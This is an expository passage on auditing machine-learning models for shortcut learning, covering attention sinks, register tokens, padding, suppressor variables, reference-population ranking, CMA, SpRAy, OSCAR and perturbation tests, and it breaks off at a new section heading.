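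Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, showed that the first token can carry useful information. They lifted the causal mask for the beginning-of-sequence token in a single layer, so that it could attend to the whole prompt. The token's vector could then be used to identify which of 500 prompts it came from in up to 68% of cases in one model and 97% in another. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on four text benchmarks rose from 56.2 to 60.9, with the same instruction to reason step by step before and after the edit. However, these results depend on the edit, since the token's vector was almost the same for every input in the unmodified models, as the causal mask implies.

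A beginning-of-sequence token that is the same in every input carries no information about which label is right, so it can't be a shortcut, but the model may still depend on it. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they had removed the beginning-of-sequence token. They argue that attention sinks, which are tokens like this one that receive a large share of the attention, keep deep models from mixing tokens too thoroughly. An occlusion test that deletes this token could therefore correctly give it a large score.

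An auditor can recognise an ordinary sink by running the model on many inputs with different labels. The sink should take a similar share each time, and its vector should hardly change. Zhu and colleagues measure this change as dispersion, which is the vectors' average distance from their mean divided by the length of that mean. A value near zero means the token carries almost no information about the input.

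Models that don't add a beginning-of-sequence token need more care, because their first token is a real word that could also be a cue. To check, the auditor can put a neutral token in front of the text. If the word drew attention only because of its position, the attention should move to the new token.

Some recent models don't need an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that can be close to zero. The head can then add almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. A very large share on the first token is therefore more suspicious in a gated model than in Llama.

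### How much a sink contributes

An attention weight doesn't measure how much a token adds to the output, although people often read it as an attribution score. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a sink whose value vector has length 0.05, and 0.1 on a content word whose value vector has length 1. The sink adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the word adds one of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The sink's share of the contribution is 0.045/0.145, or 31%, although it has 90% of the attention.

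The norm-based analysis in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the attention weight αᵢⱼ with the length of the weighted vector, ‖αᵢⱼvⱼ‖. It measures this length after applying the matrix that converts each head's output into the form the next layer uses.

The correction depends on how short the sink's vector is. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical value vector in the same head. In five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, the median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. At 0.30, the sink in the example would account for 73% of the contribution.

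Direction matters as well, because two vectors can reinforce or cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each token's vector points the same way as the head's whole output oᵢ:

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ).

These contributions sum to one for each output, and a token that opposes the output has a negative contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The last column of this table shows the example recalculated with that cosine.

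| Length of the sink's value vector | Share by attention weight | Share by length | Share by length and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 31% | 11% |
| 0.30 | 90% | 73% | 94% |

In the second row, the sink dominates, but the head's whole output has a length of only 0.27, compared with 1 if a content word had received all the attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore also compare each token's vector with the combined output of all the heads in a layer, where a head with a short output usually contributes little.

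They found that attention weight explained only 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution, compared with 45% for later tokens. In four language models, removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights damaged predictions more than removing those with the most attention. But the main test left the sinks in place because deleting them does disproportionate damage. It therefore mostly shows how well contribution weights rank tokens with content.

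A small contribution can still be necessary. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero, Llama-3.1-8B became steadily worse at predicting text. They suggest that the sink cancels a drift that builds up when a head attends slightly to many words at once.

### Separator tokens in BERT

BERT, an older language model still common in text classification, has no causal mask, so every token can attend to the whole text. It adds a classification token at the start and a separator token after each passage. According to Su and colleagues, heads in the early layers often attend to the classification token, those in the middle layers to the separators, and those in the deep layers to periods and commas. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention.

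Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Special tokens and punctuation had large attention weights, but their weighted vectors were generally short. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the heads that attended most to a separator tended to copy least from it. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Earlier researchers had also found that changing the attention on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions of missing words.

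An auditor who finds a high share on BERT's separator tokens should first check whether it is a share of attention or of attribution. If it is attention, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to may be enough to lower the share.

If their share of attribution stays high, the separators may carry information about the text. Their positions also show the length of each passage, which Du and colleagues found can predict the label in natural language inference. The auditor can check this by comparing the separators' share across labels and across texts of different lengths.

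### Background patches and register tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that trained networks produce a few tokens with unusually long vectors, mainly in background areas that contain little information. The network reuses these tokens for internal computation. A token whose own vector is long can still have a short value vector. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes background patches that attract a lot of attention and have short value vectors.

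By a late layer, the vector at a patch's position may hold information from all over the image. A heatmap drawn from that layer can therefore highlight a patch of plain sky even when the sky itself did not affect the answer. The map correctly shows where the network stores the information, but a user will probably read it as showing which pixels the information came from.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two uses of such patches. A head can attend to a patch to do nothing, as in language models, or to broadcast the same information to every other token. The two uses produce similar attention maps but different value vectors. In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and the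 heads added nearly the same vector to every token, in varying amounts.

They confirmed the distinction by changing the vectors. Setting a do-nothing sink's value vector to zero had little effect on the network's final representation of the image, but giving it an ordinary value vector disrupted the representation. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution was also disruptive. A high share on a broadcasting patch is therefore a real contribution, and multiplying by vector length won't remove it.

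Darcet and colleagues add register tokens to the input to keep the background patches free. These extra tokens correspond to no part of the image, and networks trained with them have smoother attention maps. Fesser and colleagues found that registers take over most of the sinks' attention and that both uses continue there. An auditor should therefore expect registers to receive a large share, even though they contain no pixels. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar effect without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors.

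Registers don't remove every highlight on the background. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) checks whether the highest-scoring patch lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Vision transformers did much worse on this test than convolutional networks, under several kinds of training. Registers reduced the number of long vectors, but the paper concludes that these vectors are not the root cause of the misplaced scores. It hypothesizes that because training labels describe the whole image, a network may spread information about a small object across the many background patches early in training.

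An auditor can start by measuring the vectors' lengths. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% as outliers. If the highlighted patches' vectors are among them, storage is a likely explanation, and the auditor can compute attribution for the pixels instead of the late-layer tokens.

Another check is to replace the patch with a different piece of plain background. If the network was only using the position for storage, the output should hardly change. If the output changes a lot, the patch's own content probably matters, which again suggests a shortcut.

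### Summaries stored at punctuation

A comma or period carries almost no information about a sentence's topic, but the model's vector for it can contain such information. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tests how well the preceding text can be reconstructed from a single token's vector, using fragments of Wikipedia. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation, determiners such as "the", and prepositions, and worst from nouns and adjectives. Punctuation and determiners gave the best results in every model the study examined, from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

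This shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether the model uses it through patching, which replaces some of a model's internal vectors with those from a different input. The texts were short stories about the moods of several people. Patching the mood phrases before the commas lowered the model's score by 38%, and patching only the commas lowered it by 37%, so the commas mattered about as much as the phrases. The model also relied more on the commas when the phrases were farther from the end of the prompt.

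*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) measures how much models depend on punctuation by setting groups of vectors to zero. In layers 7 to 11, GPT-2 could still answer questions when almost every vector except those of periods and question marks was zero, but its performance collapsed when only those vectors were zero. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. In a DeepSeek model, it was both only in the first layer. Heavy dependence on punctuation is therefore normal in some models and layers, but an auditor can't assume it in others.

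Newlines may serve a similar function. Su and colleagues list them among the tokens that become attention sinks, and a model could in principle also use a newline to store a plan for the next line.

Unlike a sink, a stored summary changes with the text, so the dispersion measure should be near zero for a pure sink and clearly higher for a comma that holds a summary. To find out where the summary comes from, the auditor can keep the comma and change the words before it. If the answer changes as it should, the model has used the comma to carry legitimate evidence.

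Where attribution falls depends on the layer at which the auditor computes it. In a middle layer, it may fall mostly on the comma's vector, but at the input tokens, more of it should fall on the mood words, since the summary depends on them. Some may remain on the comma, because deleting it would also remove the place where the model stores the summary. If nearly all of the input attribution is on the comma, a stored summary is a poor explanation, and the auditor should check whether the punctuation itself predicts the label.

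### Position information from image padding

At the edge of an image, part of a convolutional network's filter would hang over empty space, so most networks surround the image with zeros. These zeros tell the network where the edge is. Take a row of five identical pixels, and a filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
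| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After two layers | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The pixels are all the same, but after two layers the values vary with each pixel's distance from the nearest edge. With more layers and more varied filters, a network can learn to tell left from right and top from bottom.

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) tested this with a small second network trained to predict each location from the features of a trained image classifier. The small network did much worse when the classifier had no zero-padding. Adding padding to the small network itself improved its results, and a border two zeros wide helped more than a border of one. In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues confirmed that zero-padding leads networks to encode position and that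 networks without padding do not. They also found that position information helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

The zeros lie outside the image, so an attribution map has no pixels for them. Their effect can appear instead as attribution on the image's outermost pixels, whose contrast with the zeros marks the edge. The blue strips around the aeroplanes did appear in the map, because the developers had added them to the image itself.

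To identify the cause, an auditor can feed the network a uniform grey image. Any difference between the network's features at the edge and in the centre must come from the padding. The auditor can then move the object in a real image without changing anything else. If the output changes a lot, the network uses position.

Whether that is a fault depends on the task. A model that labels every pixel in a street scene may reasonably rely on the road usually being at the bottom. But in the stars and moons example, position was the shortcut.

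### Suppressor variables

Unlike the causes described so far, which come from the model's design, suppressors come from the data. In the earlier example, the inputs are x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise, and the best model computes x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise from x₁. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same case with a label z that is either −1 or 1.

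The best model's weights are 1 and −1, so the plain gradient gives x₂ half of the attribution on every input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that this makes the two inputs look equally important, although x₂ carries only noise. Under gradient times input, the share of x₂ is |n| / (|z + n| + |n|). With n = 3, this is 43% at z = 1, as before, and 60% at z = −1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists several popular methods that assign attribution to suppressors, including layer-wise relevance propagation.

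A model that ignored x₂ would be much less accurate. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the best guess from x₁ alone is right 63% of the time, while x₁ − x₂ is always right.

Images contain suppressors too. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) uses test images in which smoothing correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels. A model can then use a background pixel next to the object to help estimate the noise on the object, even though that pixel contains no information about the object's class. In ordinary photographs, a model could similarly use the brightness of a wall to correct for the lighting on a face.

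Researchers disagree about whether attribution on a suppressor is an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label, and argues that only features with the statistical relation should count as important. By that standard, the 50% on x₂ is a false positive, but it accurately describes the model, because the output changes whenever x₂ changes.

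For the same reason, changing the input can't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. If z = 1 and n = 3, raising x₂ from 3 to 5 changes the output from 1 to −1, just as pasting in a misleading source tag might. The auditor has to test on the data whether the suspected part predicts the label by itself. A classifier given only x₂ can do no better than guessing. But in the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, the hospital alone was a good predictor, so a model could use it as a shortcut.

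A suppressor can also fail after deployment. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and, after a change of equipment, the noise in x₂ no longer matches the noise in x₁. The model x₁ − x₂ now adds noise instead of removing it and is right only 76% of the time, while a model that used x₁ alone would be right 84% of the time.

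## Setting a threshold and working out what a flag is worth

Models that haven't learned shortcuts also put some attribution on meaningless inputs, so an auditor has to decide how much is suspicious. The auditor can decide by comparing each input with many others from the same model and flagging those with unusually high attribution. A fixed limit, such as 30% of the total, doesn't work because the normal share varies with the method, the model and the class. How far to trust a flag depends on how common shortcuts are and how often the test is wrong.

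### Why a fixed share fails

Lapuschkin and colleagues measured how much their two image classifiers relied on an object's surroundings. They divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box around the object by the average inside it, counting only pixels with positive relevance. The Fisher vector model relied heavily on water for boats and on sky for aeroplanes. The neural network had much lower ratios for most classes, but not for chairs, dining tables and sofas. These objects often appear together in photographs, and the network had learned to use each as evidence for the others. A limit strict enough for the network's other classes could therefore flag every ordinary photograph of a living room.

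Language models have the same problem, because an attention sink can take most of the attention in every prompt. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that an average attribution of 15 for some part of an image is informative only when compared with another part of the image or another version of the model.

### Ranking an input against a reference population

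A reference population is a set of inputs that the auditor runs through the same model, with the same attribution method and baseline. To check a new input, the auditor computes its share and counts how many of the n reference inputs have a share at least as high:

rank = (1 + number of reference inputs with an equal or higher share) / (n + 1).

For example, if 3 of 199 reference images have at least as much of their attribution on the border as the new image does, its rank is 4/200, or 2%. A 5% threshold would flag it even if only 12% of its attribution were on the border. An image with 60% on the border would pass if most reference images had similar shares.

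A threshold of 5% flags at most 5% of ordinary inputs on average, provided that the reference population contains only ordinary inputs from the same source as the new ones and the auditor fixed the scoring rule without using the reference inputs. Statisticians call this a conformal guarantee. It doesn't limit misses, and it can fail when the new inputs come from a different source, such as another hospital.

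Since normal shares differ between classes, an auditor may want a separate reference population for each class. These populations can't be too small, however. With only 10 reference inputs, the lowest possible rank is 1/11, or about 9%, so a threshold of 5% would never flag anything.

### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to classifiers that take both an image and a text. Its method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), flags predictions in which the balance of attribution between the two is unusual for the model.

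CMA starts by searching for a counterfactual, an edited version of the input that changes the model's prediction. Two generative models propose the edits, one for images and one for text. CMA then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited parts. The score v is the log-odds of the original prediction, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Three terms divide up the difference between the original and the counterfactual:

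- image term = v(original image, edited text) − v(both edited)
- text term = v(edited image, original text) − v(both edited)
- interaction term = v(both original) − v(original image, edited text) − v(edited image, original text) + v(both edited)

Suppose the score is 4 with the original image and text, 3 with only the original image, −1.5 with only the original text, and −2 with neither. The image term is 3 − (−2) = 5, the text term is −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5, and the interaction term is 4 − 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. The three terms add up to 6, the difference between 4 and −2. By absolute value, the image has 83% of the attribution. If there are several counterfactuals, CMA averages the scores over them.

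To rank an input, CMA puts the three signed terms on a common scale and measures the distance from the input to its 25th nearest reference input. A larger distance means the input is more atypical. CMA then calculates the rank as before, using this distance instead of the share.

Hasić and colleagues tested CMA on shortcuts planted in two datasets. The first paired handwritten digits with short text records. In one setting, a 3 × 3 marker in the corner indicated the digit 0 in 2% of the inputs. In another, a line beginning "Site:" revealed the label in 2% of the inputs. The second dataset, OpenI, consists of chest X-rays with reports, and a hospital marker on the image indicated "abnormal" in 6% of 2,182 studies.

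The cues shifted the balance sharply. On X-rays without the marker, the text had 71.7% of the attribution on average and the image 18.8%. With the marker, the image had 77.7%. This table gives the percentage of inputs that CMA flagged at each threshold:

| Inputs | 5% threshold | 10% threshold | 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no cue | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Digits, corner marker | 86.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
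| Digits, "Site:" line | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| X-rays, no cue | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| X-rays, hospital marker | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The detection rates cover only inputs where the cue contradicted the other evidence and the model followed the cue. In ordinary use, a cue usually agrees with the other evidence, and the balance may then look less unusual.

Hasić and colleagues also ranked the inputs with other attribution methods, using the same reference populations and distance measure. The AUC here is the chance that a shortcut input ranks as more atypical than an ordinary one.

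| Method | AUC on digits | AUC on X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| Gradient times input | 0.713 | 0.460 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 |

A reference population can't make up for an unsuitable attribution method. With MM-SHAP, which adds up SHAP values for each modality, shortcut inputs tended to look more typical than ordinary ones. InterSHAP, which also separates out the interaction between modalities, detected shortcuts about as well as CMA without generating any counterfactuals. CMA's advantage is in showing where the cue is. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between its edits and the planted image cue was 0.97 for digits and 0.84 for X-rays, compared with 0.56 and 0.15 for the best of the other methods. CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, or at least 125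 hours on one graphics processor for 10,000 inputs.

An unusual balance between image and text is related to a high share of attribution on meaningless input, but the two can occur separately. If a model already relied mostly on the image, its attribution could move from the lungs to a hospital marker with little change in the balance. The balance can also shift for harmless reasons. When Hasić and colleagues applied CMA to a commercial model on 47 dermatology cases, the text's average share rose from 29.8% for the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for the longest, so a long description might look suspicious among short ones. An auditor interested in padding or borders can instead rank inputs by the share on those parts.

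### How often a flag is right

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 inputs with CMA's 20% threshold, and the digit experiment's rates of 81.0% detection for the "Site:" line and 4.4% false alarms hold. If 2% of the inputs involve a shortcut, CMA flags 162 of those 200 inputs and 431 of the other 9,800, so 27% of the 593 flags are right. If 20% of the inputs involve a shortcut, CMA produces 1,620 correct flags and 352 false alarms, so 82% of the flags are right.

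In general, if π is the proportion of inputs that involve a shortcut, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

proportion of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When shortcuts are rare, the share of flags that are right depends mostly on f, which is hard to estimate from a small experiment. CMA raised no false alarms on the digits at the 10% threshold, but only 15 of the inputs had no cue. If the true false-alarm rate were 18%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 15 inputs, since 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. With that rate, the 73.8% detection rate for the "Site:" line, and shortcuts in 2% of inputs, only about 8% of flags would be right, compared with all of them if the false-alarm rate were zero. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need about 300 ordinary inputs with no false alarms.

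The 4.4% at the 20% threshold is just as uncertain. It matches two flags in 45 runs, but those runs repeated the same 15 inputs three times, so they provide less evidence than 45 different inputs would.

The true false-alarm rate is probably higher. A 20% threshold corresponds to roughly the 40 most atypical of the 200 reference digits. At most eight of the 200 contained a planted cue, so at least 32 of the 40 were ordinary. If new inputs resemble the reference population, CMA should flag about 17–20% of the ordinary ones. At 17%, only 9% of flags would be correct if shortcuts occurred in 2% of inputs, and 54% if they occurred in 20%. Hasić and colleagues note that their ranks carry no conformal guarantee, because they used the same inputs to set up the distance measure and to calibrate it.

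A flag that is right 27% of the time is still useful, because a flagged input is almost 14 times as likely as an average one to involve a shortcut. That justifies removing or inserting the suspected cue as a test, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model has a shortcut.

### Clustering attribution maps

Instead of ranking single inputs, an auditor can look for patterns across a whole dataset. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts attribution maps into groups that may correspond to different strategies of the model. It works as follows:

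1. Compute a map for every image in a class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 × 20.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Use the links to estimate how many separate groups there are, and inspect an example from each.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W. The entry of W for two maps is 1 if they are linked and 0 otherwise, and the diagonal of D gives each map's number of links. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group. For example, four maps linked in two pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. The jump after the second zero, called an eigengap, indicates two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the auditor looks for eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

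SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector model's horse class. One group focused on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two focused on the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. SpRAy also drew attention to the blue strips around aeroplanes, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they examined heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

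*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by using the spectral embedding, which the original version left unused. This embedding is an intermediate result of the clustering that describes each heatmap with a short list of numbers. Auditors can plot it in two dimensions to inspect the groups by eye, and can rank classes by their eigengaps to decide where to look first. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and averages the heatmaps in each group.

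Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how accurate the groups are. They used nine versions of five image datasets. Most had 1,000 images, with as few as ten in the smallest groups. SpRAy produced usable groups for five of the nine versions.

In one dataset, a classifier had to distinguish smiling from unsmiling faces. Smiling faces usually had a bold watermark and unsmiling ones a faint watermark, but 10 of the 500 unsmiling faces had a bold one. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the "bold" group, but only 6 of them had a bold watermark. This is the base-rate problem again. SpRAy misplaced only about 5% of the 490 faces with faint watermarks, but those 24 faces made up 80% of the group.

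Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender outlined the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have obtained the same results. SpRAy also produced groups they weren't looking for, sorting tissue images by a black bar instead of the hospital's colour cast, and faces by background colour instead of gender. These features may have been real accidental shortcuts, but there were no labels to check them against.

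### Averaging attribution by named part

SpRAy compares maps by position, so one watermark that appears in four different corners can produce four groups. Hinns and Martens avoid this with Segment Attribution Tables, which group attribution by what it falls on. A segmentation model outlines named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The auditor averages the attribution over each part's pixels, takes the absolute value, and ranks the parts within the image. The table gives each part's average attribution or rank across all images.

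In their main test, they trained networks on photographs of horses and zebras, varying the proportion of zebra images that had a watermark in a random corner. The watermark stood out clearly in the table once 15% of the zebra images had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the proportion passed 25%, so the table gave an earlier warning. In the most extreme case, the network relied on the watermark alone. It was right on every watermarked test image but only 50% of the clean ones, because it classified every animal without a watermark as a horse.

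The change between networks is better evidence than the watermark's high rank in any one table. Clark and colleagues found that watermarks attract extra attribution even in networks that never trained on them. At 15%, where accuracy had barely moved, we can't tell from the table alone whether the network had begun to rely on the watermark.

Hinns and Martens also trained two networks to recognise actions from photographs. In one network's training data, the surroundings always matched the action, with climbers on rock walls, for example. The other's included some photographs with different surroundings. In the tables for climbing, diving and fishing, this second network gave more weight to the person than the first did, but the person was the most influential part in only one of the six tables.

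The method depends on the segmentation. In the watermark test, Hinns and Martens chose 12 names in advance, including "watermark". An auditor who doesn't think of watermarks could easily leave them out.

### Comparing region rankings across models

Some shortcuts have no visible outline. A model can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for example, and may use it to predict disease if the two are correlated in the training data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for detecting this kind of reliance. OSCAR compares the model under audit with two others. One does the same task but was trained on data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is balanced across the labels. The other predicts the attribute itself.

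OSCAR has six steps:

1. Train the two comparison models.
2. Compute attribution maps for all three models on the same test images.
3. Divide each map into regions and rank them by average attribution.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per model.
5. Calculate how closely the audited model's ranking follows the attribute model's, after removing what the balanced model's ranking explains.
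6. Map the regions that contribute most to the result.

The fifth step is a partial correlation. If r_TA is the correlation between the audited model's ranking and the attribute model's, and r_TB and r_AB are their correlations with the balanced model's ranking, then

partial correlation = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)).

For example, suppose the audited model and the attribute model have a suspicious-looking correlation of 0.56. If their correlations with the balanced model are 0.8 and 0.7, the partial correlation is zero, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The two models may just be relying on the same useful regions.

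Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three pairs of attributes: hair colour and gender in face photographs, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. In the strongly biased training sets for faces and X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 images went against the correlation. Partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three tasks. As they added more images that went against the correlation, the partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces.

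Gender could be predicted from the balanced face model's internal features almost as well as from the most biased model's, with AUCs of 0.972 and 0.982, so checking whether a model contains information about the attribute would not have worked.

Achara and colleagues also used the regional maps to reduce the influence of suspicious regions inside the trained models. In one face model, this raised accuracy in the worst-affected group from 20.8% to 74.8%. With shuffled maps, accuracy averaged 21.1%, which suggests that OSCAR had found regions that mattered. On X-rays, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one model and fell slightly in the other.

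OSCAR needs a named attribute, enough data to train a balanced model, and images that are aligned with each other. It assesses the dataset as a whole, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only a few images. Achara and colleagues test significance by shuffling the regions, which treats them as independent. Neighbouring regions in a Grad-CAM map tend to have similar values, so this probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

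### Common shortcuts look typical

These methods look for departures from a norm, and a shortcut that a model uses on most inputs can become the norm. CMA worked on the planted cues partly because they were rare. The reference populations contained only four examples of each cue, so the 25th nearest neighbour of a shortcut input was always an input without that cue. If the model had relied on the same cue for 60 of 200 reference inputs, a shortcut input's 25 nearest neighbours could all have been shortcut inputs too, and the input would have looked typical.

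SpRAy has the same weakness. If every horse picture had a source tag in the same corner, the maps could form a single group, with no eigengap to reveal the tag. A Segment Attribution Table is less vulnerable, because "watermark" would still appear at the top. But when the cue is plausible, such as rock in pictures of climbers, only a person who knows what the model should use can recognise it as a shortcut. OSCAR has the problem if the balanced model relies on the same shortcut as the audited model, because the partial correlation then removes the similarity that should reveal the shortcut.

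An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing reference inputs known to lack the suspected cue, such as X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use the marker. These inputs may also differ in other ways, such as scanner type or patients' ages, so more of the flags will be false alarms.

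## Testing a suspicion by changing the input

An auditor who finds a suspicious attribution map can change the suspected part of the input and record whether the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, cut source tags out of horse photographs and pasted them onto an image of a car. Such tests directly measure how much the model depends on a cue, but an edited image or text may be so unusual that the model responds to the editing itself.

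### Five tests

The tests are, roughly from the easiest to the most expensive:

1. Remove the suspected part and record how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls.
2. Replace the part with something neutral, such as the random noise that Lapuschkin and colleagues put in place of the blue strips around aeroplanes.
3. Insert the part into clean inputs of another class and count how many predictions change.
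4. Keep only the suspected part and hide everything else.
5. Retrain the model on data without the part and compare the two models.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe two standard measures for the first and fourth tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence after removing the part, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. Both have the form

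drop = f(x) − f(x′),

where f is the probability of the model's original answer, x the original input and x′ the edited one. Suppose a model is 95% confident that a photograph shows a horse. Without the source tag its confidence is 30%, and with only the tag it is 90%. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65 and sufficiency 0.05, so the tag is doing most of the work.

A small change in a probability close to 0 or 1 can hide a large effect. A fall from 99.99% to 99% halves the log-odds, from 9.2 to 4.6, so recording both the probability and the log-odds is useful.

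One test is rarely enough because models can combine cues in different ways. For example, four simple models might answer "horse" under different conditions. We test them by removing the tag from a photograph of a horse, pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car, and showing the tag alone.

| The model answers "horse" if it finds | Horse photo without the tag | Car photo with the tag | Tag alone |
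|---|---|---|---|
| a tag | not "horse" | "horse" | "horse" |
| a horse or a tag | "horse" | "horse" | "horse" |
| a horse and a tag together | not "horse" | not "horse" | not "horse" |
| a horse | "horse" | not "horse" | not "horse" |

An auditor who only removed the tag would miss the second model's shortcut, and one who only pasted it onto cars would miss the third's.

Retraining without the tag produces a different model. If that model is just as accurate, the task doesn't require the tag, but the original model may still have used it. Retraining is more useful as a repair, and the auditor can repeat the other tests on the new model to see whether the repair worked.

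### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn the insertion test into a number. Start with inputs that don't contain the cue c and that the model doesn't already assign to class j, the class the cue is tied to. Then add the cue. The spurious score is the probability that the prediction moves to j:

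spurious score = P[f(x with c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j],

where f(x) is now the predicted class. In one of their experiments, the model estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and the cue was a hospital tag pasted onto the training images of children before puberty. If an auditor added the tag to 200 clean X-rays of older children and the model moved 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.90.

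Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every class and all three planted cues. They chose these cut-offs to get clear examples of each for experiments that evaluate attribution methods. A model with a score of 0.4 belongs to neither group, but a hospital should still worry about it.

The score can miss smaller effects because it counts only changes in the predicted class. If a cue raises the probability of class j from 5% to 30% while another class stays ahead at 60%, it adds nothing to the score. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, use a graded version, the fraction of test inputs for which

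P(class j, with the cue) − P(class j, without it) > ε.

They set ε to one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten classes, so the rise from 5% to 30% would count.

Using this measure, they found that a network can learn a cue from very few examples. They added a fixed pattern of random noise to one to three images in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000, and the resulting networks scored well above those trained on unmodified images. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

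The auditor must name a cue before computing either score. Attribution can suggest candidates, but only with the right inputs and class. A map of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight the tag, for example, so Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on inputs that contain the suspected cue, and for the class the cue is tied to.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

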